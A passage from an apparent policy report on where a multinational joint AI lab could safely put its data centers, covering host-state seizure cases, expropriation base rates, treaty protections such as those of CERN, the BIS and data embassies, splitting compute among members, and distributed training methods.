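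China answered in October by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Most of the chips Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, the last step before sale, so the Dutch had taken control of a company that could no longer finish much of its product. Carmakers on several continents warned that their production lines might stop. The Dutch government suspended its order in November, after China had begun to allow some exports.

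The court's measures stayed in force, and a year later the company is still divided. Nexperia accuses its owner, Wingtech, of building a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). It wants about $2 billion in damages, and a Dutch court has also granted it an injunction to protect its intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*, 2026). Wingtech has its own claim in Guangdong, which it provisionally values at about €1 billion (EconoTimes, *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court*, 2026).

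On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court forbade Wingtech to interfere in Nexperia's daily business and told it to withdraw some of its claims in China (Nieuws.nl's *Wingtech vecht uitspraak over Nexperia aan* (2026)). Wingtech could face penalties of up to €300 million. It plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)). The court-appointed officials are now looking for investors to take a minority or majority stake in Nexperia. They deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed doing so (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). Wingtech's shares have lost more than 70% of their value this year (Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026)).

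Whether this was a seizure is debatable. The Dutch government presented its order as a temporary measure to protect supplies, and the people now running Nexperia are suing the owner rather than the state. But it fits the definition used here, because the host used the law to take control against the owner's will. The managers' attitude also matters for a joint lab, because some of the operator's staff may decide that the host is right, though the partners might assume they would resist its orders.

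China's export ban put pressure on the Dutch within weeks because it hit carmakers everywhere. China could do this only because half of the production process was in China. If a joint lab's partners controlled something the host's data center needed, they could apply similar pressure. This leverage would weaken over time, though, because a host that expects to lose a supplier has a strong reason to start replacing it.

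### How often states expropriate

These five cases were chosen because each ended in some kind of seizure, so they can't be used to estimate how often hosts seize assets. The best figures come from political scientists and economists who study expropriation, starting with Stephen Kobrin. He counted all forced divestments of foreign firms in one industry, in one country, in one year as a single act. By that measure, 79 developing countries carried out 598 acts between 1960 and 1985, or about one per country every three and a half years. Each act affected only one industry, so the yearly risk to any one foreign firm was far lower.

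Of the more than 300 regimes that governed the 79 countries over the period, 28 carried out 374 of the acts of expropriation, or 63%. Later datasets extend the count to 2006. Expropriation became much less common after the 1970s, then rose somewhat from the mid-1990s but stayed below its earlier level. It was most common in mining and oil, and its timing followed mineral prices.

Insurance prices give another estimate of the risk. AerCap's insurers calculated, from a quote the company had received, that a year's cover against failing to get its aircraft back would have cost $900,000 per $100 million insured. If every claim were for a total loss, that price would imply a yearly risk of less than 1%. The insurers had a reason to stress this figure, since they were arguing that AerCap had chosen not to buy such cover. The policy AerCap did have began in November 2021, four months before Russia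 kept the planes.

The rate these numbers suggest, perhaps one seizure in a century, is a poor guide to a joint lab's risk, partly because the datasets leave out some relevant countries and government actions. They cover developing countries, and researchers often exclude rich democracies, reasoning that these have seized very little. Yet Britain, France and the Netherlands were the hosts in three of the five cases above, and they are the sort of country that would host a joint lab. The datasets also count only forced divestment. Iran and Wingtech both kept their shares, so neither case would clearly qualify, nor would an order requiring a lab's operator to serve only the host.

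Investors also avoid governments that look likely to seize their assets, so the recorded rate of seizures describes places that owners thought safe enough. That rate is reassuring for a joint lab only if its members choose a host with equal care. "Intelsat for AGI" instead proposes putting half of the lab's compute in the United States largely to get the United States to join, and the members would have to accept whatever risk came with that.

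The biggest difference between these cases and an AI lab is the stakes. A copper mine earns money over decades, its value moves with the copper price, and cash can make up for losing it. Even so, states have tended to expropriate when prices were high, as the decision rule would suggest. The value of controlling an AI lab could rise much faster, perhaps within the few weeks when a training run ends and the first test results come in. The average rate of seizures over many quiet years is a poor guide to the risk in those weeks.

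Military value doesn't always lead to seizure. Several countries have hosted American nuclear weapons for decades without trying to take them, and partners would presumably retaliate harder over a frontier model than over a mine. The base rate of seizure is therefore a reasonable guide to the lab's early years, when it has chips but no exceptional model, but a very poor guide to a crisis once it has one.

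### Shared bodies that no host has seized

Many international projects have never had this problem. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, has operated on the Swiss-French border since the 1950s with money from many countries. Neither host has tried to take it over, probably because they would gain almost nothing. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results, so both countries already get the science, and the machines would be of little use without the visiting physicists. Under the decision rule, the value of sole control is hardly greater than the value of staying in, so even a small penalty would deter a takeover.

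France has hosted shared projects with very different stakes. It refused to deliver Iran's enriched uranium. But it hosts ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose members include the United States, China and Russia, and Russia has remained a member and kept supplying parts since it invaded Ukraine. ITER produces no power and has no secret that would decide a war. The difference in stakes probably explains why France treated the two projects differently. The comparison is imperfect, because Iran had stopped its payments and a treaty protects ITER more firmly than a company contract protected Iran's shares.

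Urenco, the British-Dutch-German uranium enrichment company, is better evidence than CERN that host states can show restraint when the stakes are fairly high. Its centrifuges could in principle make material for weapons, and no host has seized them. CERN's hosts have little to gain from seizing it, so its record doesn't show that a joint AI lab would be safe.

### What the cases imply for the decision rule

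The value of sole control, V, should allow for what the host gains by keeping the asset from others, a motive Britain had in 1914. Suppose that in the worked example denial is worth 50 to the host, whether or not the seized assets work. Seizing is then worth 300p + 50 − 50, and to deter it the partners would have to lower p below one-third rather than one-half. Kill switches and locks on the weights would therefore have to be more reliable against a host that fears its partners.

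The assumed probability of 0.8 that seized assets will work for the host looks about right for a lab with no safeguards, and may be low. The ships, the canal, the enrichment plant and most of the planes worked for their hosts. Nexperia was the exception, because an essential part of its production was in another country. A probability of 0.95 would raise the value of seizing from 190 to 235. Partners should not count on departing staff or missing spare parts to lower the probability quickly.

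The penalty term, C, is the one most likely to be overstated in the worked example. Hosts took control within days or weeks, while the owners waited years for their money.

| Case | Time from trigger to control | Time from control to payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ottoman battleships | 3 days | Never; Turkey gave up its claim after 9 years |
| Suez Canal Company | 7 days | Settlement after 2 years |
| Eurodif | None; a French operator already ran the plant | Final settlement after 12 years |
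| Leased aircraft | 14 days | First large settlements after 17 months |
| Nexperia | Days | No settlement after 14 months |

A government in a crisis cares less about a penalty that will fall on a later government. If the penalty of 50 came after twelve years, as in the Eurodif case, and the host discounted the future at 10% a year, the penalty would count as only 16 when the host decided whether to seize. Seizing would then be worth 224. To deter the host with a penalty twelve years away, the partners would need one of about 440 rather than 140. China's export ban worked on the Dutch because it took effect within days and did not depend on a court. Expropriation also seems to have been rarer where governments were in economic trouble and depended on international lenders, but this would hardly constrain a rich host.

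The value of staying in, S, can collapse before the host has done anything to the lab. Egypt nationalized the canal company a week after the United States withdrew its offer to help fund Egypt's dam. Russia kept the leased planes after the European Union had banned new leases and the owners had begun demanding their property back, so honoring the contracts would have left it with neither the planes nor the goodwill. If the partners in the worked example respond to some other quarrel by suspending the host from the lab and imposing all their penalties at once, the host suffers those penalties whether it seizes or not, and it has no membership left to lose. It then gains 240 by seizing and nothing by holding back. Partners who want to punish a host for something else should therefore keep some penalties in reserve and leave it a way back into the project for as long as it holds their machines.

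## Choosing a neutral host and the legal protection it can give

Penalties tend to come late, so partners may do better with a host that would gain little from seizing the data centers. A neutral host here means a state that has no frontier AI project of its own and takes no side in the members' rivalries. It would have few companies, ministries or army units ready to use a million chips.

Suppose the five governments in the worked example build in a small sixth country instead. Sole control is worth 120 to that host rather than 300, most of it from renting out the machines. Fees, jobs and guaranteed access to the model still make hosting worth 100. Even before the partners install any locks, seizing the lab would bring the host 120 × 0.8 − 50 = 46, less than half of what it gets by leaving the lab alone. This holds only if nobody else is bribing or threatening the host.

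### What the site needs

Electricity rules out many neutral countries. The frontier training run that Belfield projected for 2030 would draw five gigawatts. Switzerland and Singapore each use about 57 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 6.5 gigawatts, so the site would need about three-quarters as much power as either country uses now. The million chips in the worked example would need roughly 1.4 gigawatts if they were actual H100s, more than a fifth of either country's use. Ireland is also militarily neutral, but data centers already use more than a fifth of its electricity. Norway and Canada have more power to spare, but both belong to NATO.

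Delay is the next drawback. In *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modeled a 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries over a twelve-year life. They estimate that each year of delay at a US site costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the site's total value of roughly $10 billion. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less, $441 million. They also estimate that a typical project takes 22 months from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. They did not model Switzerland or Singapore.

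Partners can compare that cost with the risk of seizure. If building in a safer host country takes a year longer, and a seizure would destroy the site's whole value, the delay is worthwhile when the safer host cuts the lifetime chance of seizure by more than 5.5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 4%. This threshold is only a rough guide, because the Carnegie model counts lost sales, whereas a joint lab that starts a year late also falls behind its rivals, and a 100-megawatt site is too small for frontier training. The delay matters less under a plan that bans frontier training elsewhere.

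Access to chips depends more on the country that exports them than on the host, because the exporter can refuse a license for a site in any other country. Training does not need to happen near users, which makes a distant host less of a problem.

A remote site makes it harder for any one member to seize the data center, but also for the others to rescue it. Geography can also let neighboring countries block access to the host. Almost everything that reaches Switzerland by land crosses a member of the European Union, and Kazakhstan's main rail routes run through Russia and China. Data centers are also hard to defend against attack. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that losing cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Reinforced buildings and air defenses help, but they are expensive and may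 not stop a long campaign of attacks with cheap drones.

### What a host-state agreement can promise

A host-state agreement is a treaty between an international body and the country where it is based. The main protection it gives is usually inviolability, which means the host's officials may not enter the body's premises without permission.

The terms of CERN's treaty with Switzerland, the *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955), would give a joint lab legal protection against much of the scenario at the start of this report. Swiss officials need the director-general's express consent to enter CERN. Its property is immune from search, requisition, confiscation, expropriation and any other interference by a public authority, wherever it is and whoever holds it, so the same terms would cover a joint lab's chips in the hands of a contractor.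 Swiss immigration restrictions don't apply to CERN's staff, so the police could not simply send foreign staff home. Swiss staff are less secure because in a mobilization the director-general can only ask the government to defer their call-up, and a lab that relied on local technicians could lose them.

Article 26 limits much of this protection. Nothing in the treaty affects the Swiss government's right to take "all useful precautions" for the country's security. The government must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on measures that protect CERN's interests, but it doesn't have to wait for consent. A government that seized an AI lab would almost certainly call it a matter of national security, so the exception covers the case the partners fear. The later *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization* (2004), which extends similar protection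 to CERN's property in other member states, has the same exception and adds public order to it. Switzerland's *Host State Act* (2007) also lets the government revoke immunities or rescind agreements if it finds that a body has abused them.

Switzerland accepted stricter terms in 1930 for the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank in Basel that serves the world's central banks. Its charter makes the bank's property and the deposits it holds "immune in time of peace and in time of war" from expropriation, requisition, seizure and similar measures. The charter has no exception for Swiss security, and the bank's statutes prevail over any present or future Swiss law that conflicts with them. In the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930), Switzerland also promised Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan not to repeal or change the charter without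 their agreement. The promise first ran for 15 years, but within months the parties extended it for as long as the bank exists.

| Agreement | Exception for the host's security | Who can take the host to arbitration | How the host can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS, 1930 | None | The bank, or any of the six governments | Only with the six governments' agreement |
| CERN and Switzerland, 1955 | Yes | CERN | Two years' notice, if talks on revising it fail |
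| Estonia and Luxembourg, 2017 | None, apart from fire and similar emergencies | Estonia | 24 months' notice |

A joint lab should copy the BIS arrangement that lets each government bring its own case against the host. If only the lab could bring a case, the host could prevent one by replacing or intimidating the lab's director.

None of these texts provides for anyone to enforce it. Each sends disputes to a small panel of arbitrators. Under the CERN and Estonian agreements, the president of the International Court of Justice can fill an empty seat on the panel, but the court has no part in the ruling. The arbitrators can declare that the host broke the treaty, but the partner governments have to make it comply. Arbitration is also slow to start. Estonia and Luxembourg would form their tribunal only after a dispute began, and either side would have to wait three months before asking for help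 with a missing arbitrator. By then, on jhallard's estimate, a seized model would already be falling behind the frontier. CERN's treaty is better designed because it calls for a tribunal from the day the treaty takes effect.

Even before any ruling, a treaty removes the host's excuse that it was merely applying its own law, and gives officials and judges in the host country a reason to refuse a seizure order. It may also help the partners agree that a seizure has taken place. These effects raise C in the decision rule, though probably not by much unless the partners have already agreed how to respond.

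A country may refuse to host a frontier AI lab without a security exception. Unlike the BIS, which holds money, an AI lab could endanger the host's population if it had an accident or lost control of a dangerous model, so the host would reasonably want the right to send someone in. The partners could let a joint inspection team that includes host officials enter at an hour's notice, while still forbidding the host to give orders to the operator or remove anything. Because the host controls the grid connection, the partners should also add a duty to keep the electricity on, which the CERN and BIS texts lack.

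### Data embassies

The closest legal model for a government's computers in another country is the data embassy, a protected space abroad where a state keeps its own data and systems. Estonia created the first one in Luxembourg to preserve government records if its systems at home failed. The Chambre des Députés' *Agreement between the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg and the Republic of Estonia* (2017) contains the treaty and Luxembourg's official explanation of it. Despite its name, the site is not legally an embassy. The Vienna Convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it, and the agreement gives no immunity to the people who work there.

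The premises are "exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution", the equipment is immune from legal process, and the stored data count as Estonian state archives. Luxembourg also may not restrict the site's communications. A similar clause in a joint lab's treaty would forbid the kind of order that locked foreigners out of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Luxembourg's officials may enter without permission only in a fire or another emergency that needs immediate protective measures and could endanger safety. That exception is narrow for backup servers, but it could be wide for a lab with a frontier model unless the treaty defined what counts as an emergency.

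Luxembourg has no use for Estonia's land registry, so a decade of leaving it alone would be weak evidence of how Luxembourg would treat a frontier model. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026), a guide for governments, considers backup fairly well established but running live systems or large AI workloads abroad much less tested. It warns that the credibility of a host's guarantees under pressure is uncertain, and that pressure can take ordinary forms, such as tariffs, slow permits and compliance checks. A partner might struggle to tell whether these were deliberate. Only a few countries have formal data embassy agreements now, but Davison (2026), in *Boom in data embassies predicted as nations combat ‘digital bullseye’ risk*, reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that at least 15% of countries in volatile regions will have them by 2029.

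Several countries are already promoting themselves as hosts. In December 2025 Switzerland made "digital host state" one of its three digital priorities for 2026, mainly to strengthen data centers and cloud services for the international organizations in Geneva (Swiss Federal Council, *Federal Council adopts Digital Switzerland Strategy 2026*, 2025). The next month Alexandre Fasel, a senior Swiss diplomat, said in Davos that he expected a competitive market for hosting and that Switzerland would do well in it because of its neutrality and stability (Digital Watch, *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI*, 2026). He was offering to host other countries' data and AI work, which falls far short of offering several gigawatts to a frontier lab.

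Proton, a privacy and security firm in Geneva, no longer trusted Switzerland to host its AI servers because of proposed changes to surveillance law, according to Swissinfo's *Proton does not trust Switzerland to host its AI servers* (2025). The dispute was still going on in September 2026, when Zhang (2026) described the conflict between policing and the privacy business in *Switzerland juggles fighting crime against threat to tech-privacy industry*. A treaty could exempt a joint lab from such laws, but the episode shows that a stable country can change its rules within the life of a data center.

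Other hosts offer protection through their own legislation. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) describes a draft Saudi law with three kinds of "hub". A private hub would operate only under the guest country's law. In an extended hub, an operator or its customers could run their work under that law, and a virtual hub would do the same for machines that several customers share. Bahrain already lets foreign law govern designated cloud services, case by case. Such laws are quicker to arrange than a treaty but easier to undo, because the legislature or ruler that passed them can repeal them. A joint lab should therefore treat them as a supplement to a treaty.

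### How neutral arrangements have held up

The first serious test of the BIS charter came after Germany occupied Prague on March 15, 1939. Three days later the Czechoslovak central bank, now under German control, ordered the BIS to transfer about 23 tonnes of gold to the German central bank's account at the BIS. The Bank of England held this gold in London in the BIS's name. The BIS obeyed the order, and the Bank of England moved the gold from one BIS account to the other. Britain froze about 27 tonnes more that the Czechoslovaks held directly at the Bank of England. But ministers told Parliament that the treaties protecting the BIS prevented them from blocking its instructions.

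Switzerland had kept its promise, and nobody had seized anything from the bank. The depositor had signed the order, effectively at gunpoint, and the immunity that protected the gold from governments also prevented them from saving it. A joint lab could lose its weights in the same way if an occupied or coerced member still had valid credentials. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg partly addresses this risk. If the agreement ends and Luxembourg cannot identify Estonia's authorized representative, it must keep the data safe and hand them only to a legal representative. A joint lab's treaty should go further and let the other members suspend the credentials of a government that has lost control of its territory.

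If the host country belongs to a larger bloc, the bloc may be able to freeze assets held there. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union froze the Russian central bank's reserves, although states normally treat one another's central bank assets as immune from seizure. About €190 billion of the reserves were at Euroclear, a company in Brussels that holds securities for banks around the world. Russia still owns the money but can't use it, and since 2024 the EU has sent Ukraine most of the profits that Euroclear earns on it.

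In 2025 other governments wanted to use the frozen Russian assets to back a large loan to Ukraine. Belgium resisted because it feared Russian lawsuits and retaliation, and it demanded that the rest of the EU share the risk without limit. In December EU leaders gave up on the plan for the time being and borrowed €90 billion themselves. But a week earlier they had changed the legal basis of the freeze so that it no longer needed unanimous renewal every six months, which meant Belgium could not end it alone. For a joint lab, a small host's fear of retaliation gives some protection against outright confiscation but much less against a freeze, which is enough to cut a partner off.

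Belgium, a NATO member, never claimed to be neutral in Russia's war with Ukraine. Switzerland did, but it adopted the EU's sanctions four days after the invasion and has blocked about 7.4 billion francs of Russian central bank reserves. In August 2022 Russia refused to let Swiss diplomats represent Ukraine's interests in Moscow, saying Switzerland was no longer neutral. A state that expects a conflict with the West may therefore hesitate to keep a model in Switzerland.

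Military use makes neutrality even harder. *Google's business dealings with Israel* (Gajardo and Fichter, 2026) reports that Google supplies Israel with cloud services that were partly developed in Switzerland and may also serve military purposes. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state need not stop belligerents from using its telephone and telegraph lines, but any restriction must apply equally to both sides. Nobody has settled whether this rule covers AI services. If it does, and two members of a joint lab go to war with each other, the host could lawfully cut off both members' access.

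A more encouraging example is the reserve of reactor fuel that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) owns in eastern Kazakhstan. It holds up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for countries that lose their normal supply. The agency signed a host-state agreement in 2015, opened the site in 2017 and filled it by the end of 2019. Kazakhstan has not interfered with it, even during the unrest of January 2022, when the president called in Russian-led troops. But Kazakhstan is the world's largest uranium producer and has little reason to seize a single reactor's worth of fuel. The location also has drawbacks, since the IAEA needed transit agreements with Russia and China to be sure it could move the uranium.

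No agreement with a host country can guarantee a data center's physical safety, as Brookings points out. On March 1, 2026, during an American military operation against Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Brookings reports structural damage, power cuts and further damage from the water used by fire-suppression systems. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence work. Bahrain's law on foreign data could not protect against such an attack.

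The strikes also made hosting there more expensive. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model of data centers in the Emirates, a short war that delayed construction by six months would leave returns about 1.7% below those in the United States. The gap would grow to 7.8% if a long war added a year's delay and raised insurance and building costs. These losses are modest for a commercial investor, who can put the next data center elsewhere, but a successful strike on a joint lab's only core site could end the project.

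Those data centers belonged to an American company, so the strikes don't prove that Iran would attack a neutral lab. But they suggest that attackers care more about whom a data center serves than about which country it is in. A lab that worked for one side's army would make its host a target. The Tony Blair Institute warns hosts not to assume that their existing defense guarantees cover foreign systems on their territory.

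### If a great power leans on the host

The main objection to a small neutral host is that it can't resist a more powerful state. Great powers guaranteed the neutrality of Belgium in 1839 and of Luxembourg in 1867, but Germany invaded both in 1914 and again in 1940. Britain went to war in 1914 partly over the Belgian guarantee, but most of Belgium stayed under occupation for four years. Sweden stayed out of the Second World War but let German troops cross the country by rail until 1943. The lab's host might similarly stay formally neutral while giving a powerful neighbor access to the model.

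A neutral site removes the host's own motive for seizing the data center, but not the motive of a great power that can pressure the host. The worked example shows how little pressure it might take. Seizing was worth 46 to the neutral host and staying was worth 100, so a great power could make seizing the better choice by offering a reward of more than 54, or by threatening more than 54 worth of harm if the host refused. If the great power would get as much from the site as the original host in the example, it could expect 300 × 0.8 = 240. After paying the host, it would still have about 186, before any penalties of its own.

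Defenders of a neutral site can reply that coercing a foreign government is slow and conspicuous. A US president can take over an American data center with a letter to an American company. To get the same result abroad, he has to persuade or frighten another government, whose ministers may stall, leak or ask his rivals for help. An invasion takes longer to prepare and is harder to hide. This might give the partners days or weeks to copy the weights elsewhere and disable the site.

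The partners can also promise in advance to cover the host's losses from refusing. If they covered losses of up to 60 on the same scale, a threat of 54 would no longer be enough. Belgium wanted a similar guarantee from the EU before it would agree to the use of Russia's frozen assets, which suggests that small hosts take such guarantees seriously and that partners find them expensive to give.

The reply is convincing when two great powers both belong to the project and each would rather protect the host than let the other take the lab. It is much weaker for a lab run by middle powers, because none of them could credibly defend a small host against the United States or China. Those partners may be better off choosing a larger host from among themselves, even though it would have more to gain from seizing the lab.

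### Sites at sea and in orbit

Almost every site outside national territory still has a host under international law, though some planners hope to avoid the problem by building there. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is subject to the exclusive jurisdiction of its flag state, with a few exceptions such as piracy. A fixed platform within 200 nautical miles of the shore comes under the coastal state. Farther out, no state can claim the water, but the platform would still depend on some country's ports, cables and navy. In space, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 leaves jurisdiction with the state that registers the object, and states that launch an object together must choose one of them to register it. The partners in the International Space Station got around this by registering their modules separately, so that each kept jurisdiction over its own. The registering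 state could still order its company on the ground to change the commands it sends to the data center. Police would find an orbital site very hard to board, but it would also be hard to repair, and no easier to defend against a country with anti-satellite missiles.

### Sites the United States and China could both accept

The United States would want a host that can keep the weights from Chinese spies, while China would want one that does not comply with American sanctions. Singapore, the example Hausenloy and colleagues gave, would struggle to find the electricity, and the US Navy uses its port facilities. Switzerland is a familiar meeting place, and American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Geneva in May 2025, but it is also short of power, and its sanctions on Russia would worry China. The Emirates can build quickly and have plenty of energy, but American companies are behind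 the largest projects there, and Iran has publicly threatened one of them, OpenAI's Stargate UAE. Kazakhstan borders both China and Russia, which would probably rule it out for the United States.

None of these looks acceptable to both governments as the only site for frontier training. A smaller facility, such as a vault for a backup copy of the weights, is more plausible and would need very little power. The American and Chinese central banks already both belong to the BIS in Basel, whose charter has lasted since 1930. A host without many chips would gain almost nothing by taking the backup. The backup would also weaken the position of whichever country held the main data center, since that country could no longer deprive the others of the model. The partners would still need their own chips to run it, so a neutral vault is most useful to members that already host some of the project's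 data centers.

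## Splitting the data centers among the members

A member that hosts part of a joint lab can seize only that part. If the other members host the rest and have their own copies of the model, they can continue without that member, and a seizure meant only to deny them the model would fail. How well splitting the data centers works depends on how much compute each side would have after the seizure, including compute outside the lab.

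### The atomic plan of 1946

The idea comes from the first attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In early 1946 Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee on American atomic policy. A board of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, wrote its plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, released that March, proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs.

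The consultants did not think the authority could defend its plants against their host countries, because a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles around the world, under a plan written into the authority's charter. A state that seized the plants on its own soil would then gain little, because other states would have similar ones. They called this a strategic balance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has since suggested distributing an AI project's data centers for a similar reason.

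The balance also relied on delay. The consultants estimated that a host would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to affect a war, and its rivals could use that year to prepare. They wanted to keep stockpiles small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. Bernard Baruch gave a similar figure when he presented the American plan to the UN on June 14, 1946. According to *Evatt to Chifley and Makin* (1946), Evatt's cable to the Australian government that day with the main parts of the speech, Baruch thought a seized plant might give a "malevolent nation" a bomb within twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. But he was counting the time to a first bomb, and he presumed that nobody would start a war with only one.

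*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also describes a conflict between strategy and energy. The reactors would produce a lot of power as a by-product, so countries short of energy would want them nearby. The consultants proposed choosing the country on strategic grounds and letting it decide where to put the plant. Data centers use power instead of supplying it, so an energy shortage is a reason not to host one, but splitting the lab reduces the power each host must supply. If the worked example's million chips were divided equally among five sites, each site would need about 280 megawatts, or 4% of Switzerland's average electricity use, compared with more than a fifth for a single site.

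### The quarrel over quotas

A UN commission spent three years on the American plan. According to Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), the commission's second report, in September 1947, called for spreading out plants and stockpiles to minimize the military advantage of seizing them. The commission wanted the treaty to set the principles for where they would go, because these decisions affected world security too much to leave to the new agency. A British paper in the United Nations' *International Control of Atomic Energy* (1949) called for "quotas" of dangerous facilities but gave no numbers.

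The Soviet Union rejected international ownership. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko called the plan a sort of international trust run by American monopolies. Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet delegate, said that inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of Soviet military targets. He suggested quotas for sharing out raw materials and atomic fuel, without international ownership.

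The most useful objection for a joint AI lab was about the order of events. According to United Nations records, Yakov Malik complained in 1949 that international control would begin with raw materials, while American plants stayed outside it indefinitely. Canada's delegate had suggested producing only as much nuclear fuel as existing plants needed. Malik replied that he had not heard of any such plants in Britain, Canada or France, so the limit would leave all production in the United States. The American delegate challenged him to cite the passage in the plan that put control of raw materials first.

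Malik had a point about the transition. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made control of raw materials the authority's first job. It also reassured Americans that the existing plants would stay in the United States throughout the transition, so the country would be in a favorable position if the plan broke down. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

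A joint lab could have the same problem, because the United States already has most of the machines and can build more of them sooner than many allies. By the Carnegie estimates, a site in Germany would take a year and a half longer than one in the United States. If all the sites started together, the American half of the lab might run alone for that long. The treaty should therefore fix the order of construction as well as the final shares, and forbid the lab from training a frontier model until the other members' sites are running. Changing those rules should require every host's consent.

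### Urenco's three plants

Urenco, the uranium enrichment company, has used such a split for decades. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed its founding treaty in 1970, and it now has plants at Capenhurst in England, Almelo in the Netherlands and Gronau in Germany, as well as a later one in New Mexico. If one of the three governments seized the plant on its soil, the other two could still enrich uranium. West Germany accepted a less balanced split until the Gronau plant opened in 1985.

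Urenco shows that several governments can run sensitive plants in different countries as one business. It is weaker evidence that splitting up the plants prevented a seizure, because none of the three governments had much reason to seize one. Britain already had nuclear weapons, and the Netherlands and West Germany had promised not to build any and relied on NATO for protection.

### Why AI gives less warning

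*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) draws lessons for other powerful technologies from the atomic negotiations. The comparison with AI is weakest on timing. A state that seized an enrichment plant would still have to produce the material and build the bombs, but a host that seizes a data center with a finished model already running can give the model new work the same day. If the main danger is what the host can do with that model, the other members would not get the year of warning.

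On the other hand, model weights are easier to share than uranium. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided the American lead in atomic energy into knowledge, which would spread, and physical facilities, which would take other countries years to match. Weights are like the knowledge, because the lab can send every member a full copy as soon as training ends, so a seizure would not give the host sole possession of the model. Chips are more like the facilities, because a member without enough of them cannot get more in a crisis.

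The members regain some of the warning time if the danger lies in the next model. Suppose training it would take four months on all of the lab's million chips, and that training time depends only on the number of chips. A host that left with 20% of the chips would need 20 months, while the other members, working together, would need five. With 50%, each side would need eight months. With 70%, the host would need just under six months and the other members more than thirteen.

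This calculation ignores more efficient methods, which AI may help to find. Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" note considers a scenario in which AI becomes 100,000 times more compute-efficient within a year. A modest lead in chips might then become a large lead in capability before the other side could catch up. The partners should therefore judge the balance by the compute each side would have in the first weeks after a break, without counting chips they hope to buy later.

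### How to train one model in several countries

The partners must also be able to train a model together without putting most of the chips in one place. Until recently, the difficulty of doing this was a serious objection to splitting the lab. In ordinary training, each group of chips works on different data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The groups then average their results after every step, and a step may take only seconds. For a model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, this would mean sending 16 trillion bits every time. Over an internet link carrying five gigabits a second, that would take about 53 minutes.

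Researchers at Google DeepMind published a way around this in 2023, called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for a fixed number of steps, H. It then compares its new weights with the ones it started from. The sites average these differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ_start − θ_m)

Here M is the number of sites, θ_start is the set of weights they all began with, and θ_m is the set that site m ended with. A second procedure uses the average, Δ, to update the shared model, and all the sites start again from the result. Because the sites exchange data only once every H steps, total traffic falls by a factor of H. A later version also sends the model in fragments at different times, so the link does not have to carry it all at once.

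Good fiber makes the remaining traffic manageable. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated training over long-distance links and found that about five bits per weight were enough in a small test. At that precision, one wavelength of light in a 1,000-kilometer fiber could carry updates for 158 billion weights a second. An update to a trillion-weight model would take about six seconds on one wavelength, and a single fiber carries many. The signal takes about five milliseconds to travel that far, which hardly matters when the sites communicate every few minutes.

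Small errors can still ruin a long training run. In one of Reddy's tests, rounding each value to four bits made the final result 1.8% worse after 40 rounds but 86% worse after 640, because the sites' copies of the model drifted apart. The problem disappeared when the central hub applied the same rounded update to its own copy. Missing 2% of the rounds did little harm. These results come mostly from a network with only 22,000 weights, so they are weak evidence about a frontier model late in training.

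Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes the most relevant method for a joint lab. Each site trains at its own speed, whereas earlier versions made every site wait for the slowest. The sites send updates to a central synchronizer, which waits for a minimum number of sites and then allows a short grace period for the others. It gives more weight to updates from sites that have processed more data. If one site fails, the others continue training, and the failed site catches up when it returns.

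The Google team simulated hardware failures in very large clusters, assuming each chip failed about once a year. With 1.2 million chips in a single group, the system spent 58% of its capacity on useful work. Dividing the chips into four independent groups raised this to 82%, and eight groups raised it to 88%. But these figures don't show that using several countries is more efficient, because the groups could all be in one building. The team's real experiments used only thousands of chips.

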